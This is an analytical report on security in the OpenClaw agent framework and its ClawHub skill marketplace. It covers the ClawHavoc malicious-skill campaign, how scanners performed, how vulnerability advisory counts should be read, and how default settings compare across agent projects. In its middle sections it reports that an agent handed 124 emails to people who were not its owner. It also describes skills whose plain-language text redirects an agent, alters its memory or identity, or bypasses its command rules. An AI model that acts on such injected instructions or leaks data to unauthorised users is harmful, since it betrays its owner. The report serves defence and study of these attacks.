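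Steinberger objects to how the researchers presented these results. He writes that they ran OpenClaw with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, then described the outcome as if this were the default setup. He says they later added a short acknowledgment that they had disabled the guardrails. He argues that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent," and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools.

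He is right that this was not a normal installation. Administrator rights and disabled guardrails are not the defaults, and a new install doesn't accept commands from everyone on a server. But two of the conditions he lists resemble the defaults in the project's documentation three months later, which let the agent run any command on the host without approval and left the sandbox off.

Shapira et al. wanted to establish that certain agent failures can happen, and a single example is enough for that. They did not try to measure how often agents fail, so their results don't predict what will happen to a careful person who uses a private agent alone.

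The failures in the study are more relevant to companies, where the people who message an agent are often not its owner. The agent that handed over 124 emails needed only access to a mailbox, not administrator rights. A sandbox would probably not have helped, because a mail assistant has to read the mail. Steinberger recommends separate agents and credentials for groups that don't trust each other. This would have prevented many of the failures, which are good evidence that companies should follow his advice.

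### The founder's case and the critics'

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it is open source and so many people examined it. The maintainers have fixed authentication bugs, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in how the program asks for approval. They also moved functions out of the core into plugins and changed how the program stores credentials to make passwords and keys less likely to end up in prompts or logs. Releases used to depend on Steinberger alone, but two people now prepare them with scripted checks.

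He also writes that most of the hardening protects against threats from other users, which most owners never face. To retrofit security, the maintainers tightened the lists of permitted senders and accepted that some features would stop working for people who had no need for the change, since the old behavior was fine for an assistant with one user.

The advisories only partly support this account. CVE-2026-25253 endangered single owners whose gateways were private. The faulty sender checks also put them at risk, because a stranger who could pass as a trusted contact could give orders to a personal assistant. The trust model is supposed to keep such strangers out, so fixing the checks gave single owners a protection they already expected.

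Openness probably sped up the repairs. Outside researchers could read the code and the maintainers' changes, and reported hundreds of flaws in a few months. But many of those flaws came from choices that a design review could have caught before release, such as accepting names that anyone can change. CertiK calls the result "massive security debt" and advises non-technical users to wait for more mature versions.

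The maintainers leave several protections to the owner, and this is the weakest part of their defense. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes how non-technical owners may not know about a risk, may not find clear instructions, or may lack the skill to follow them. It also cites tests by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. That figure depends on the scenarios the researchers chose, and OpenClaw has changed since, but it suggests that owners can't rely on the defaults alone.

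### Companies and the shared sessions of version 2.0

The maintainers accept company use only when a team shares an agent for business alone and all its members belong to the same trust boundary. The company should give the agent its own machine or container and its own accounts, and keep employees' personal accounts off it. If everyone in a Slack workspace can message the agent, any of them can make it use its tools, and one person's message can affect files and results that others rely on.

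This advice is sound, but a company team often does not fit within a single trust boundary. Colleagues may trust each other's intentions without being entitled to the same information. If a manager gives the shared agent access to salary records, an employee who is allowed to message the agent may be able to obtain them. An outsider who takes over an employee's chat account gains the same access.

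Version 2.0 made sharing a standard feature. OpenClaw's developers wanted to hand tasks to one another without losing the agent's context, so they built shared cloud sessions, in which several people can follow or take over the same work. According to Open Source For You, roles and permissions control access, and remote machines can work on a task without directly receiving the model provider's credentials. But people who share a gateway are still within one trust boundary. The roles can help colleagues work together, but the maintainers don't offer them as protection against a hostile colleague.

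The new version is also easier to install because it can use a ChatGPT or Claude subscription already on the computer and leaves most configuration until after the first conversation. This will attract more people who never look at the settings. Critics in The Register's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) noted that the release included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. A new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk, so a program that can read the owner's files may be able to read them too.

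Users can move their old conversations into a new database when they upgrade, and the update keeps an archive of older records. If they later go back to an earlier version, conversations from after the move don't automatically appear there. An owner whose upgrade breaks something must either return to a version that doesn't show recent conversations or stay on the new one until the maintainers fix it.

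## ClawHub: a skill marketplace opened before it was vetted

OpenClaw's maintainers decide what goes into the program, but anyone can write a skill for it. Users can get skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, which also hosts plugins made of ordinary code. In late January 2026, attackers began filling ClawHub with skills that tricked people into installing password-stealing software. At the time, ClawHub checked how old a publisher's account was but did not check the skill itself.

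### Why a text file can do harm

A skill is a bundle of files built around one text document that tells the agent how and when to do a task. The agent loads the full text when the skill's description seems useful for the task at hand (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). Skills can include scripts, but on May 31, 2026 only about 10% of the 67,453 skills in the paper's data had code files. Most of the others were a single page of instructions.

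Malware checks on an ordinary plugin can focus on its code, but a skill can do harm with a single sentence of text, because OpenClaw's agent treats that text like instructions from its owner. According to the security company Snyk (2026), a malicious skill can also alter the memory that the agent keeps between sessions.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit, because it can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. The mail or cloud service receives what looks like a normal request from its customer. A malicious skill may also get past OpenClaw's own controls. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that worked entirely through the text the model read, and so bypassed the rules that decide which commands may run.

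### One week, one text file

Publishing on ClawHub required a skill file and a GitHub account at least a week old. According to the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the age rule "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors."

The waiting period slowed attackers very little, because they had to wait only once per account and could then publish any number of skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis by the security company Antiy, which traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. No marketplace tied publishers to verified identities, so nobody could have distinguished these accounts from those of honest newcomers in advance. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would probably have slowed attackers more, and few honest authors would have noticed it.

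Reviewing every skill by hand was not realistic. By Snyk's count, authors published fewer than 50 skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 a day by early February. Snyk's researchers recommended that marketplaces scan skills automatically and hold only those with critical problems for human review. In their data, 13.4% of skills had such a problem, so at 500 new skills a day the maintainers would still have had to review almost 70, a heavy load for volunteers.

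### The ClawHavoc campaign

Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to January 27–29. A second wave brought the total above 230 by February 1. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) was among the first public warnings, and Snyk credits it as the first to document a coordinated campaign.

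The security company Koi published the most cited count in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), written as a first-person account by an OpenClaw agent named Alex. Alex and the researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and Yomtov checked every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which they named ClawHavoc.

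The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's command-line program. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install another program, which was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, private chats, keys to other computers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware could record what the user typed.

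The remaining six skills worked differently. Two were apparently functional tools for a betting site, but they contained a backdoor. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out OpenClaw's credentials file.

Researchers disagree about how new this was. *ASTELD* (2026) describes ClawHavoc as the start of a new class of attack that uses plain language instead of code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds less that is new in its analysis of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite to deliver malware that behaved much like malware in older package registries. The evidence favors this second view of what attackers did in early 2026. Plain-language attacks on the agent itself are possible, and a few skills tried to rewrite the agent's instructions about its own identity and goals, but most attackers tricked people, or agents acting for them, into installing ordinary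 malware.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi counted skills, not infected computers, and Snyk says it doesn't assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack. Download counts are unreliable because attackers can inflate them.

### Where the 12% and the 36% come from

The 341 malicious skills Koi found made up 11.9% of the marketplace, which is where the claim that 12% of ClawHub skills were malicious comes from. The figure was accurate for a few days. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had nearly quadrupled to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

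A Snyk study (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*) used fixed rules and language models to scan 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. The scanners found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, roughly 100. The claim that 36% of skills contain prompt injection is wrong. It comes from the study's count of skills with at least one security issue of any kind, which was 1,467, or 36.8%. Many of these issues were risks that an honest skill can have, such as reading web pages that strangers can edit or having access to a bank account.

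Snyk's own blog post started the confusion. Its headline gives prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but the body gives the correct prompt injection rate of 2.6% and says the researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills. The post also says 10.9% of ClawHub skills expose passwords or keys. In the technical report, that share is 0.7%, and 10.9% is the share with suspicious downloads.

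Even the 2.6% figure includes more than prompt injection in the usual sense. Snyk's category covers any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, and its published sample scan flags a fake installation step as one. The researchers detected prompt injection in 91% of the confirmed malicious skills, but some of that text may have been meant to deceive people rather than models.

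Later writers have introduced further errors. *ASTELD* attributes Koi's figure of 824 to Bitdefender, another security company. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender's published estimate was that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Snyk found 283 skills with "critical" flaws that exposed credentials. That is 7.1% of the 3,984 skills, which matches the technical report's figure for careless handling of credentials, which the researchers rank one level below critical.

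Other methods produced much lower counts. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills against a standard list of risks in language-model software and identified 49 as likely malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | An agent and a researcher, who checked every finding |
| Koi, February 16 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% | Koi's continued scanning |
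| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Scanners, then researchers by hand |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Researchers' audit |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated review |

Snyk's 76 is a minimum, since the team did not have time to review everything its scanners flagged. The May figure covers only skills that were still public, so it should exclude those that moderators had already removed. It reflects ClawHub's own review of the remaining skills and is a poor measure of how many malicious skills attackers had uploaded. Antiy's 1,184, dated February 5, is higher than Koi's count eleven days later, so the two companies presumably counted differently. Each of these numbers should be quoted with its date and method.

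### Takedowns and scans

Steinberger first responded by adding a button for users to report skills, on February 2 or 3 according to Secure Blink. By May, once more than three people had reported a skill, ClawHub hid it until a moderator reviewed it. Koi also gave ClawHub its full list of skills to remove. When Snyk published its findings on February 5, eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available, and some of them followed patterns that OpenSourceMalware had already described.

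A takedown protects only people who haven't installed the skill yet, because it doesn't delete copies on users' computers or make stolen passwords safe again. Snyk advised users to review their installed skills, replace any credentials a bad skill could have reached, and check the agent's memory files for changes. Koi released a tool that compares installed skills with its list. Owners who didn't follow security news had little reason to do any of this.

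Later in February, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). VirusTotal first compares a fingerprint of the skill with its records. If it finds no earlier analysis, a language model reviews the whole bundle and summarizes what the skill does, such as downloading outside code or sending data over the network. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills every day in case one that seemed safe is not.

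This came within weeks of the first attacks, whereas Langflow took about three years to turn its login on by default. The ClawHub team had an easier job in one respect, because it runs the only copy of the registry. A new check there protects every later download without operators having to upgrade.

OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent do something harmful "won't trigger a virus signature," and the maintainers expected some false alarms. At first the scan ran after publication, so a skill could be public before anyone knew the result. By the end of May, according to Koc and colleagues, skills had to go through the checks before they appeared in the catalog.

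Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch code or instructions from an outside address while they run. A developer can change what such a skill does without publishing a new version, so neither a scan at publication nor a daily scan of the files would detect the change. The researchers' example is a skill that regularly re-downloads its own instructions from Moltbook, a social network for agents. They don't accuse Moltbook of any attack, but whoever controls the site could give new instructions to every agent that uses the skill.

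### ClawHub's own scanner

ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, was running by March 10, the date of a verdict shown on one of the registry's pages (ClawHub, 2026). ClawScan uses a language model to weigh the VirusTotal result, a search for dangerous patterns in the files, and the output of SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses a skill's instructions and the access it asks for. It also considers who published the skill and its moderation history. According to ClawHub, ClawScan doesn't run the skill, so it can miss behavior that appears only in use.

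Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, compared the three tools' results for all 67,453 skills. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one tool flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one tool and 468 by all three.

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 14. Among the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. The results differ because VirusTotal's antivirus engines recognize known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector picks out skills that ask for too much access or don't disclose what they do. If ClawHub had blocked everything SkillSpector flagged, it would have removed nearly half the marketplace and still kept most of the malicious skills. For 50 of the 206, no other tool had raised a warning, and ClawScan relied on the publisher's record and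 other context.

ClawScan's accuracy is unknown. Its verdicts come from a language model, and the researchers have not yet published human judgments to compare them with. They ask readers not to treat the labels as the truth. The 206 also include at least one skill that ClawHub rejected on policy grounds, though it was no threat to the person who installed it. The skill was a browsing tool whose author openly advertised ways around websites' defenses against bots.

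The label "suspicious" causes more trouble, because ClawScan gave it to 37.8% of all skills. That figure is close to Snyk's 36.8% and just as easy to misread. Koc and colleagues use the label to mean that a person should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill was a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not fully disclosed how it accepted commands. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got the highest possible risk score from SkillSpector but a clean verdict from ClawScan, because it was open about what it did. These distinctions are useful to experts, but other users mostly learn to ignore warnings when more than a third of skills carry one.

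### False alarms, appeals and automatic penalties

This caution has hurt honest skill authors. In about a month in spring 2026, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. Around 460 of them, nearly two thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because this count includes only authors who noticed the label and chose to appeal. Handling these appeals also leaves moderators less time for real attacks. By May, authors could start a limited number of rescans themselves.

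The scanners raise false alarms, and they don't reliably stop attackers either. The security company Trail of Bits reported in June 2026 that it had got malicious skills past the detectors of ClawHub and other marketplaces.

The rules for publishers have become stricter since then. In June, ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* described reports, temporary holds, bans and an appeal form. By late November, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* had added a daily check for signs of abuse by publishers. A publisher who crosses the threshold gets an automatic warning, and if the signs persist after a deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without a human decision. Weaker signals don't lead to automatic penalties. OpenClaw doesn't promise a warning before acting on obvious abuse. Unlike removing skills one by one, these measures deal with the accounts behind an attack like ClawHavoc.

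*Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) drew attention to publishers who register names that users associate with someone else. In June, the moderation page offered only an ordinary report for such cases. The November rules add a separate process for organizations to show that a name belongs to them.

ClawHub still lets anyone upload skills if their GitHub account is old enough, according to the November edition of OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. An unofficial guide, also titled *ClawHub*, puts the minimum age at 14 days, twice the original week.

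### What older registries had already learned

Malicious add-ons for agents predate ClawHub. In September 2025, Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package on the JavaScript registry npm, was stealing email. The package was an unofficial MCP server that let agents send mail through the service Postmark. Its developer published several harmless versions and then one that secretly sent him a copy of every message. The logins that MCP introduced in 2025 could not have prevented this, because users had deliberately connected the server to their mail.

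The ClawHavoc skills were malicious when published, and a scan before publication could have caught many of them. Postmark-mcp would have passed such a scan because its malicious code was only added in a later update. Attackers have since used the same method with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that, according to the research group Zenity Labs, attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code that steals credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, though not every download means a victim.

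A campaign outside ClawHub shows that copies of a malicious skill can remain available after a takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes how an attacker had been publishing look-alikes of popular coding-agent skills since July. The attacker's original account is gone, but on November 26 the security company AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public code repositories, 413 of which were forks (copies made by other users). One malicious skill was still on the marketplace skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

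Older registries had already faced all of these problems. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa assistant, which found weak vetting and developers who changed what a skill did after approval. On PyPI, the main registry for Python code, researchers found that malicious packages remained available through mirror sites after being discovered. Browser stores kept extensions that closely resembled ones they had already dealt with. Attackers had also used misleading names on npm and PyPI for years.

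The attacks on ClawHub were therefore foreseeable, and the missing checks fit the definition of security debt. An automated malware scan would have let anyone publish, as npm and PyPI did while they grew, without the long approval waits that can deter authors from a small project. ClawHub's maintainers were able to add one within weeks when they had to. Scanning before the marketplace opened would probably have stopped some of the known malware that made up most of the first wave, but not all of it, because much of it was hosted elsewhere and the skill contained only the instruction to fetch it. Scanning would also have missed some plain-language attacks and skills that changed later.

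## What counts of advisories show and do not show

Researchers who counted malicious skills on ClawHub got different totals because they used different dates and methods. Counts of vulnerabilities in the frameworks also depend on date and method, yet people use them to rank software by safety. A long list of advisories may mean a program is badly made, or that many people have examined it. OpenClaw is a good test case because it has more reviewed advisories than any other project on GitHub and its founder has published how many reports the maintainers rejected.

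### How OpenClaw's maintainers sorted 1,309 reports

OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports through GitHub between January 10 and April 30, 2026, about 12 a day, according to Steinberger's post. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still open. Handling a report used to mean stopping all other work to reproduce and fix the problem, which Steinberger found annoying at five reports a year and impossible at fifteen a day.

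Of the 109 reports marked critical, the maintainers closed 95 (87%) and published 14. They published about 43% of the other 1,200, so critical reports were much less likely to be published. Steinberger blames researchers' incentives, because a CVE against such a well-known project helps their careers. Some reporters treated it as a flaw that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that someone who already has the login token can do damage. Maintainers can also lower a rating before they publish, which would move some valid reports out of the critical group.

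The project made these rulings itself, and it judged which reports were invalid using a trust model that assumes one trusted operator per gateway. GitHub generally shows closed reports only to the people involved, so outside researchers can't check the 746 rulings. A company that shares one gateway among its staff might consider some of the rejected problems serious.

Projects differ on whether a dangerous default counts as a vulnerability. IBM assigned a CVE to Langflow's automatic login, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers would probably reject a report about their own default of running commands without approval. Advisory counts can therefore differ even between projects with similarly dangerous defaults.

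### Why the totals for one project differ

Published advisory totals for OpenClaw range from 73 to 629. The lowest is from Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, written the day after Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI. The Texas A&M study appears twice in the table below because its first version, *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), used an earlier snapshot. The two highest totals are from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026).

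| Source | Counted up to (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | February 16 | 73 | Published advisories |
| Suwansathit and colleagues, first version | February | 190 | Advisories filed against OpenClaw |
| CertiK | March 18 | over 280 | GitHub advisories, of which over 100 CVEs |
| Suwansathit and colleagues, later version | April 15 | 470 | Advisories filed since January 31 |
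| OpenClaw | April 30 | 535 | Published advisories, without the 746 closed reports |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 15 | 602 | Published advisories since January 31 |
| Segal and colleagues | September 23 | 629 | Advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed |

The dates explain most of the increase, but some writers also repeat old figures. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), by the security company 360, gave a total of more than 535 for May 11, which matches OpenClaw's figure for April 30. Zhang and colleagues found 602 only four days later.

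The count also depends on the database. By CertiK's figures, a count of only CVEs in March would have included roughly a third of the advisories. Segal and colleagues counted only reviewed advisories, and by September GitHub's reviewers were weeks behind, so the September total is missing an unknown number of newer ones. This could explain why it is only 27 higher than the total for May. The small rise could also mean that researchers were running out of flaws to find, and Steinberger did write in the spring that fewer reports were arriving.

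### What OpenClawBench had to leave out

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether automated code scanners could have caught OpenClaw's flaws. For each advisory, they needed the code from just before the fix. GitHub's advisory data doesn't identify the change that fixed a flaw, so they looked it up in the OSV database.

OpenClawBench, a test set for scanners, contains 446 of the 602 advisories. It excludes 130 whose fix could not be recovered and 26 that involved no code in JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages the scanners could read. The excluded advisories may describe real flaws, but findings from the benchmark apply only to flaws with a traceable fix, which may differ from the rest.

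The benchmark contains 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low ratings, so about a third are high or critical. The share was roughly two thirds among the first 73 advisories, which Fort tallied by reporter in February. One would expect this drop if researchers found the worst problems first and milder ones later, which supports the view that OpenClaw's list is long partly because people kept looking. The maintainers may also have become stricter about giving high ratings.

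Two standard scanners together detected 31.3% of the 217 advisories published from April 1 on. After the researchers added rules for agent software, written using only earlier advisories, one scanner detected 66.8% and the other 75.1%. This measure is generous, because any warning in a file that the maintainers later changed counted as a detection, even if it concerned a different problem.

The researchers ran the improved scanners on OpenClaw's code from June and checked 50 warnings by hand, of which only 6 were correct. A count of scanner warnings is therefore a much worse guide to a framework's safety than a count of advisories. A clean result from a standard scanner is not reassuring either, because standard scanners missed more than two thirds of the known flaws.

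### A record year for all open-source software

Before adding an advisory to the main part of GitHub's database, reviewers match the flaw to the right software package, confirm which versions it affects and look for duplicates. Segal and colleagues found 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 by September 23, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years.

OpenClaw accounts for 6% of the 2026 total. Without it, the total for less than nine months of 2026 would still be more than two and a half times that of any of those full years. A project that became popular in 2026 will therefore have a longer list of advisories than an equally flawed project that became popular in 2023.

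The reports behind these advisories came from many people. In Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), GitHub's Madison Ficorilli compares the first three months of 2026 with the 90 days before. Reports rose fourfold, and the numbers of reporters and affected projects both more than doubled. No single reporter sent more than about 3% of the total.

The surge continued into the spring, with private reports across GitHub rising from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May (GitHub, *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, 2026). Part of the increase may be due to easier reporting, since more than 1.7 million repositories now accept private reports.

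Decisions by the database's staff also affect the counts. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, the programming language Go had an unusually large share of the advisories reviewed in 2025, largely because GitHub went back to look for ones it had missed, not because Go software had become worse.

### AI-found flaws and AI-written reports

AI tools can find real flaws that people have overlooked, which increases the number of advisories a project publishes. They can also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which maintainers have to read and reject.

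Fort's company, AISLE, searched OpenClaw for about two weeks with an autonomous AI system. It reported the vulnerabilities in 15 of the first 73 published advisories, more than any other reporter. The most serious, scored 9.4, let an anonymous caller reach the agent and its tools by phone. The maintainers fixed all 15. Fort has a commercial reason to publicize these results, but the advisories name their reporters, so anyone can check his count. The same system also found 12 CVEs in OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts had reviewed for decades, so this kind of search raises advisory counts for carefully maintained projects too.

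PraisonAI, another agent framework, shows how much one intensive search can add to a project's advisory count. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* (Costa, 2026) examines all 1,352 reviewed advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026. PraisonAI had 120 of them, 38 published on June 18. Many trace the flaw through the code in the same detailed style, so Costa attributes them to a systematic audit, though she can't tell whether the auditors used AI. PraisonAI has about 2% of OpenClaw's GitHub stars but roughly a fifth as many advisories. Its maintainers have released fixes for all 120, so the high count does not mean they neglected the software.

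The best-known project affected by false vulnerability reports is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. In January 2026, the project ended its reward program for vulnerability reports because it had received too many that sounded technical and named real functions but described nothing an attacker could use.

False reports mostly inflate the number of reports a project receives, such as OpenClaw's 1,309. They affect the list of published advisories much less because maintainers reject them before publication. GitHub says it still grants 91–94% of CVE requests, as it did before the surge, and sees no clear decline in their quality. But maintainers typically request a CVE after accepting a report, so the steady rate doesn't measure how many bad reports they had to read first.

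The number of reports can also exceed the number of flaws, because different people using similar AI tools find the same ones. Valsorda, who formerly led security work on Go, considers many of these bugs "shallow" for language models. He writes that maintainers can now ban someone who sends poor reports and wait for a better report of the same vulnerability. He has also become much less inclined to use coordinated disclosure, in which reporters and maintainers keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, because an attacker with the same tools may find it in the meantime.

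### The gap between a fix and an alert

In an open-source project, anyone can see a fix once the maintainers add it to the public code. An attacker can study the change to find the flaw, while a user who hasn't heard about the flaw has no particular reason to update. The time between the public fix and users hearing about the flaw therefore matters more to them than the number of advisories.

Developers often learn of a flaw from Dependabot, a GitHub tool that relies on reviewed advisories to warn them that their software uses a vulnerable package. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) used data up to August 2025 to measure the time from the release of the first fixed version to the end of GitHub's review. The median was 2 days for advisories that maintainers had published on GitHub themselves and 28 days for those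 from the US National Vulnerability Database. For the slowest tenth of advisories, the delay was at least 79 days for the first group and 673 days for the second.

Review then slowed as reports increased. Even for advisories that maintainers had published on GitHub, the median wait between publication and review grew sharply during 2026. Those that entered the reviewed database in January had waited 0.4 days, May's had waited 5.7 days, and by September the figure was 41.4 days. Reviewers can check a complete advisory in minutes, but many advisories lack the package name or the affected versions, which reviewers have to reconstruct. GitHub says that it handles critical issues first and that publishing without checks would cause more false alarms. Reviewers also work in bursts, so a monthly total of reviewed advisories partly reflects when they caught up.

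Six weeks is much longer than the 20 hours attackers took to start exploiting Langflow's public-flow flaw. That attack was unusually fast, but a developer who waits for an automatic alert may still give attackers a head start. AI tools that help write fixes have not shortened the wait. Segal and colleagues identified 448 advisories whose linked code changes credit an AI agent, and GitHub did not review them any faster than other advisories from the same months.

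People who monitor only CVEs miss some flaws. In Costa's data, 12% of all advisories and 20% of those for AI tools had no CVE. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database that covers such cases, but she took the figures from public records.

People who installed OpenClaw as a finished program have even less help, because Dependabot checks the packages a software project uses, not the programs installed on a computer. They are better off installing OpenClaw's updates promptly than waiting to hear about a particular flaw.

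### Comparing one framework with another

*Dangerous by default*, an analysis of OpenClaw's CVE record, compares OpenClaw with LangChain and Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Both are two to three years older than OpenClaw, and neither had more than 100 CVEs in its first month. The comparison is accurate but is weak evidence about quality, because LangChain's first month came years before the surge in reports, when fewer people were searching for flaws in AI software and their tools were weaker.

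The projects are also different kinds of software. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer who builds on a library such as LangChain decides what the resulting program may do, whereas OpenClaw is a finished program that runs with its user's full privileges. Costa counted six advisories for LangChain and its related packages in the half year when PraisonAI had 120. But flaws in how developers use LangChain can be listed under other projects, as the one in Langflow's CSV Agent was.

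*Dangerous by default* is more convincing about consequences. OpenClaw's worst flaws let an attacker run commands on a computer where the agent can also reach the owner's email, calendar and files, while the worst Ollama flaw in the comparison lets someone steal or corrupt a model. The paper understates LangChain's problems by placing its worst flaw in optional features, because the December 2025 flaw that could expose developers' API keys was in the core package. Still, OpenClaw's broad access to its owner's accounts makes a comparable mistake more harmful there, however many people have examined the code.

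Comparisons by severity need more care. Costa found that 71% of the advisories for AI tools were high or critical, against 45% for other Python packages. The count alone misleads, since the mature packages aiohttp and pypdf had 29 and 26 advisories, but only 3% of aiohttp's and none of pypdf's were high or critical. For PraisonAI the share was 83%. Among JavaScript projects, Safety's *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like* gives 55.4% for the workflow builder n8n and 75.5% for Flowise, which resembles Langflow. OpenClaw's share in OpenClawBench is about a third. The lower share does not show that OpenClaw is safer than Flowise, because researchers have searched OpenClaw long enough to report many minor flaws, and its trust model treats some serious dangers as out of scope.

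Advisory counts are most reliable for comparing types of flaws. Safety found that 204 of 550 OpenClaw advisories, or 37.1%, involved authorization, meaning the program didn't properly check whether someone was allowed to do something. Costa found that access-control mistakes of this kind made up about a third of the flaws in Python AI tools, while the most common flaw in web frameworks was cross-site scripting, in which a site passes an attacker's code to its visitors. Authorization bypass was also the largest category in OpenClawBench, with 77 advisories. All three counts draw on GitHub's advisories and their labels, so they are not fully independent. But they cover different languages and many projects, and extra attention from researchers does not by itself explain why the same weakness is so common in agent software.

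Intensive searching explains much of the length of OpenClaw's advisory list, but the causes of the flaws, such as the scattered sender checks, also point to a weakness in its design. A fair ranking of frameworks would require one team to spend the same effort on each and judge them all by the same trust model, which none of these studies did.

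## How the cases compare and how far a changed default reaches

The table applies the five questions from the start to each project.

| Project | First default | First opt-in control | Default changed | Existing installations | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow (product) | Every visitor is an administrator | Login, 2023 | October 2026 | Upgrading turns login on unless a saved setting overrides it | Attackers hijacked servers for a botnet |
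| LangChain (library) | Model-written code runs without confirmation | None before the default changed | 2024, in two steps | Old behavior until the developer upgrades | Researchers' demonstrations |
| MCP (protocol) | No common login | Shared login method, March 2025 | Not changed; login is still optional | Old versions keep working | Open servers, one with over 5,000 customer records |
| OpenClaw (personal agent) | Gateway login only if set up; sandbox off | Both available by January 2026 | Login in late January 2026; sandbox still off in August | Owners must update | Criminal offered access to an owner's computer |
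| ClawHub (marketplace) | Week-old accounts can publish unscanned skills | None; users could only report skills | February 2026 | New checks don't remove installed skills | Hundreds of malicious skills; victims unknown |

The OpenClaw entry in the last column comes from VentureBeat. On February 22, 2026, a criminal advertised control of a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which had stored conversations about family and finances in unencrypted files. The listing shows what an intruder gains from such an assistant, but not whether the intruder got in through OpenClaw.

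Langflow left its login optional for about three years, and MCP's has been optional since March 2025. OpenClaw required login within weeks, when it had far fewer users to disrupt. LangChain and ClawHub had no optional phase because their maintainers made the protection the default when they introduced it.

The projects also differ in who has to act before a new default protects anyone. ClawHub's team can make the change for everyone at once, while OpenClaw and Langflow depend on each owner or operator, and LangChain depends on each application's developer. An MCP change spreads most slowly because the developers of both the client and the server have to adopt it.

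### Who receives a new default

A new default applies immediately to new installations of the latest version. Existing installations get it only if someone upgrades them and no saved setting preserves the old value, and many servers are not upgraded.

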